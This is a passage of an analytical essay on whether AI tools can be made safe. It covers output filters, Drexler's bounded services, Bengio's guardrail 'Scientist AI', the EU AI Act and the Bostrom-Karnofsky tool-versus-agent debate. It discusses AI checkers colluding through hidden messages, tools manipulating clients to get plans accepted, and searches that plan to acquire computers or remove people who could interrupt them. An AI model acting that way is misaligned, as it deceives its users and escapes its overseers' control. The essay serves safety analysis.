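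The tool could pass if its developers let it choose only from 200 proteins that laboratories had already found safe for a particular use. But that would leave 7.6 bits of uncertainty about its output, instead of the 432 bits for a free choice of 100 amino acids, and the tool could never design anything new. People use a protein designer to find sequences that nobody has examined, so nobody can confirm in advance that all of them are safe.

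The last case is a powerful general-purpose model behind a legal-move filter. The model may know how to write computer viruses and persuade people, but the filter lets through only one legal move each turn. If the filter works and the model has no other connection to the world, every safety claim that follows from the kind of output alone applies to this system just as it does to Stockfish. Those claims still hold if the developers retrain the model, if nobody understands how it works, or if it would do terrible things given the chance.

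These safety claims hold whatever is inside the model, so people can establish them by checking the filter and the connections, which are much simpler than the model. For the same reason, the claims don't show what is inside it. A thousand harmless games would be no evidence that the model was safe to connect to an email account. And although Stockfish and the model have the same Y, the model is far more likely to put a message to a human reader in its moves, because it contains knowledge about human readers.

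The filtered model is also a counterexample to a more pessimistic argument by Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who suspect that no simple procedure could prove a highly intelligent system safe. They argue that such a system can't know for certain what it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict its decision, the system could run the procedure on itself and know its decision before weighing the reasons, which they think is impossible.

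But a simple inspection of the filter does prove that the model will make a legal move. If the model inspected the filter itself, it would establish only that its move would be legal, and it would still have to work out which one to play. The argument works only where a system's deliberation could lead to an action outside the target set, as it could for the far less confined systems that worry Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They also grant that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions of safety.

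### Translation as a bounded service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of superhuman AI from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, without building a single agent that pursues goals of its own. His main example is translation, which he describes as a function from strings to strings. A translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still be to take in one piece of text, return another and stop.

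That description alone supports very few safety claims, because it also fits any chatbot. Even an honest translator can do harm. If it leaves "once" in English when translating "take once a day" for a Spanish medicine label, a patient could read the dose as eleven a day, because "once" means eleven in Spanish.

Drexler's argument depends more on how developers would train the translator. If they reward it for good translations and penalise it for using computing power, he expects training to remove abilities that don't help with translation, just as engineers leave passenger seats out of a racing car. This premise is about which members of Y the system will tend to produce, and it's plausible for a small system with a strict limit on computing power. But general-purpose language models now do a great deal of translation, and they can also write software and give medical advice. Developers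 could still build a translator that does nothing else, but they haven't needed to do so to compete in the market.

Another of Drexler's premises is that a system can't reveal information it has never received and can't work out, however obscure its internal workings. An engine given only chess positions can't spell out a company's passwords in its moves, except by an extraordinary coincidence. This fills part of a gap in the table, because knowing what information went in can rule out leaks of particular secrets, even though knowing the kind of output can't rule out hidden messages. Drexler accepts that the limit is fuzzy, since a capable system can infer things it wasn't given.

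Hidden messages matter most when AI systems check each other's work, because a designer and its checker could collude. Drexler recommends using many different systems, assigning some to find faults, and wiping their memories between tasks. Collusion would then fail if even one critic did not take part. This is a sensible way to make collusion harder, but critics that miss the same flaws could all accept a bad design without exchanging messages.

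Drexler doesn't claim that bounded services are safe in general. He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He also warns that criminals could use the services, and that systems that give people what they think they want can still cause enormous problems.

### Chainsaws and tigers

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* bases its case for AI tools on three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. The chapter *Engineering the future* treats the combination of all three as the real danger and systems with only one as the least worrying. Its examples of the latter are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (highly capable).

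AlphaGo passes the test because placing a stone on a Go board doesn't harm anyone. A program that designs toxic molecules fails it, though it can be just as narrow and just as dependent on a person to start it and read its answer. Aguirre's three properties put both programs in the same group.

Aguirre recognizes that narrow tools can be dangerous. He writes that a tool is neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The comparison works well for loss of control, since a chainsaw doesn't act on its own, but it is less reassuring about how the owner might use it. Aguirre wants strict limits on the public release of tools that could help people make weapons. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, he supports measures including legal liability, limits on access and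 external guardrails. The claim that a protein designer is safe needs extra premises of this kind.

When a tool acts on its own, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a probability and a reason to believe it. The test shows where that probability could come from. A filtered chess engine has zero probability of making a physically harmful move on a website because of the filter. To get the probability for a protein designer, someone would have to estimate how often it produces unsafe strings and how many of them the screening misses. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually supply many of these guarantees, which he calls a very ambitious program.

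AlphaGo shows that Aguirre's contrast between AI and machines such as cars and toasters is too simple. In another chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he writes that cars and toasters are controllable by construction, whereas AI is "grown rather than designed" and inherently unpredictable. AlphaGo's developers grew it by training, and its moves astonished professionals, yet Aguirre calls it very controllable. People could control the kind of output it produced and where that output went.

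### A scientist that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would come up with theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

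As a guardrail, the Scientist AI could have a very small set of possible outputs, Y. If it gives a probability of harm to two decimal places, it has only 101 possible answers, so less than seven bits of uncertainty remain about which one it will give. But an agent could still go ahead with an action that cuts off a city's power if the guardrail answers 0.00.

The guardrail therefore has to give correct answers, and knowing the kind of output can't establish that it will. Bengio and colleagues instead base their case on how they would train the system. Its training objective wouldn't depend on its effects on the real world, so it would have no incentive to steer events. It would also learn to explain what people say, including their lies, rather than imitate it. If this worked, it would support the claim about benign aims that knowing Y leaves open, but the form of the answers can't show whether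 it worked.

Even a perfectly calibrated guardrail leaves some risk. If it allows 10,000 actions and each has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, about 50 will cause harm. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know how many actions it will apply to and how bad the harm could be.

Bengio and colleagues also list ways to make ordinary AI agents safer. Developers could narrow an agent's knowledge, restrict its actions, shorten the period it can plan for, or add a guardrail. Restricting its actions shrinks Y, the set of outputs it can produce. A guardrail blocks some members of Y after the agent has proposed them. Narrowing its knowledge or shortening its planning period doesn't change Y, but changes which members the agent is likely to choose, so developers need evidence that these two measures work.

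### "Intended purpose" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates many AI systems according to their intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

A program that ranks films for a viewer and one that ranks job applicants for an employer can both return an ordered list. The Act places few duties on the film program but treats the applicant program as high-risk, because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses. In the terms of the test, lawmakers based the distinction on the consumer rather than on Y. That makes sense, since a bad list of applicants can keep someone out of a career, which is much worse than wasting a viewer's evening.

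The law takes some account of how limited a task is. A system used in one of the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, and poses no significant risk. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, however narrow its task.

Unlike a mask, however, a stated purpose doesn't block any outputs, so writing "for drug discovery only" in a manual removes nothing from Y. The researchers who turned their drug-discovery program towards toxic molecules only had to change its scoring. The Act partly accounts for this. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, and a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, since no single purpose describes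 them.

These duties give companies a reason to keep a system to its stated use, so they are some evidence of how people will use it. They do much less to deter someone who already intends to break the law. Protein design isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a protein-design system may fail the test and still fall largely outside these rules.

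### What a tool's search might find

The idea of a safe AI tool is older than these proposals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes but has no reason to trick him. It scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the decision to him. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* quotes his distinction between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would score highest, but the tool describes that action while the agent carries it out.

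The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that this may not make a very powerful tool safe. People would use such a tool on problems they can't solve themselves, by defining success and letting it search for a solution. A strong enough search might find one that meets the definition but that nobody foresaw or wanted. If people then carried it out, the result would be as bad as if the tool had done so. Bostrom's examples of strange solutions include the evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio. He also worried that a sophisticated search might plan its own work, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computers or getting rid of people who could interrupt it.

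Arithmetic shows why a stronger search can be more dangerous even when harmful solutions are rare. Suppose one candidate in a billion is harmful, that harmful candidates happen to score best, and that a tool picks the best of N random candidates. The chance that it picks a harmful one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ.

This chance is about one in a million with a thousand candidates and 63% with a billion. A tool may therefore have a clean record only because its search has been weak, which is close to Bostrom's explanation of why ordinary software hasn't caused a catastrophe. But if Y ⊆ S_c, no candidate is harmful, so the chance stays at zero however hard the tool searches.

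For a tool that writes plans, Y contains many plans outside the safe set, so people have to choose among them. *Tools versus agents* points out that this may be harder than it sounds. A tool asked how to achieve a goal might return a very long list, mostly of ways to kill or lobotomise everyone, with the good plans far down the list or missing. If one plan in a thousand were good and someone read 20 at random, they would have about a 2% chance of seeing a good one, though they would at least learn from the bad plans that their definition of success was terrible.

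A harmful plan may also look attractive. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for almost any goal would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the tool is the most powerful resource its owner has. The plan might be worded as advice to save time by letting the software place orders and send emails itself. The output would still be only text, but anyone who followed it would give the system a much larger Y.

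*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several further problems that Bostrom saw with systems that only answer questions. Such a system might steer its users towards easy questions so that it could answer more of them correctly. Even a system that stayed confined could help someone with bad intentions.

Drexler gives the best reply to Bostrom by asking what the search is scoring. Suppose a planning tool considers two plans. The first would be worth 10 points to the client if followed, but it sounds unappealing, and the client would accept an honest description of it only 40% of the time. The second would be worth 6 points, and the client would accept it 90% of the time. A rejected plan is worth nothing.

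Suppose the developers score the tool on what happens in the world. The better plan is worth 10 points and has a 40% chance of acceptance, so it scores 4 on average. The worse plan is worth 6 points and has a 90% chance, so it scores 5.4. This way of scoring rewards manipulation, because the tool does best by exaggerating the merits of the better plan. If that raises the plan's chance of acceptance to 90%, its average score rises to 9.

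Drexler would score each plan on what would happen if the client followed it. The better plan earns 10 and the other earns 6, however likely the client is to accept either, so exaggeration doesn't raise a plan's score. Katja Grace, who led the reading group, similarly suggests that a tool should search for a plan that would work, not for words that would get a plan carried out. A plan that sounds dreadful can still rank first under this approach, but the reader will see how bad it is.

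This scoring doesn't reward honesty either, because an honest description and an exaggerated one earn the same 10 points. Some other part of the design has to make the descriptions honest.

Drexler also answers the worry about a search that plans its own work. He would divide an engineering design tool into parts that discuss the client's wishes, turn them into a specification, generate designs, simulate them and screen the results. No part would have the job of improving itself or changing the world, and training would penalise each part for using resources on anything outside its job. Developers could strengthen this by restricting each part to its own kind of output, so that the part that generates designs could emit only designs, whatever its search found.

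These measures work well against manipulation and against tools that reach beyond their outputs. They protect less against a plan that meets the specification and is honestly described but causes harm that neither the tool nor its client detected. Drexler accepts this and says avoiding such plans depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. Bostrom's objection therefore still largely holds where people can't list and test for most of what could go wrong, as with a plan to reorganise a country's food supply.

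Drexler also warns that if developers compete for customers who prefer the tool whose advice sounds best, those developers may go back to rewarding persuasion. He expects the leading concern to be people who deliberately use AI to deceive others for profit and power.
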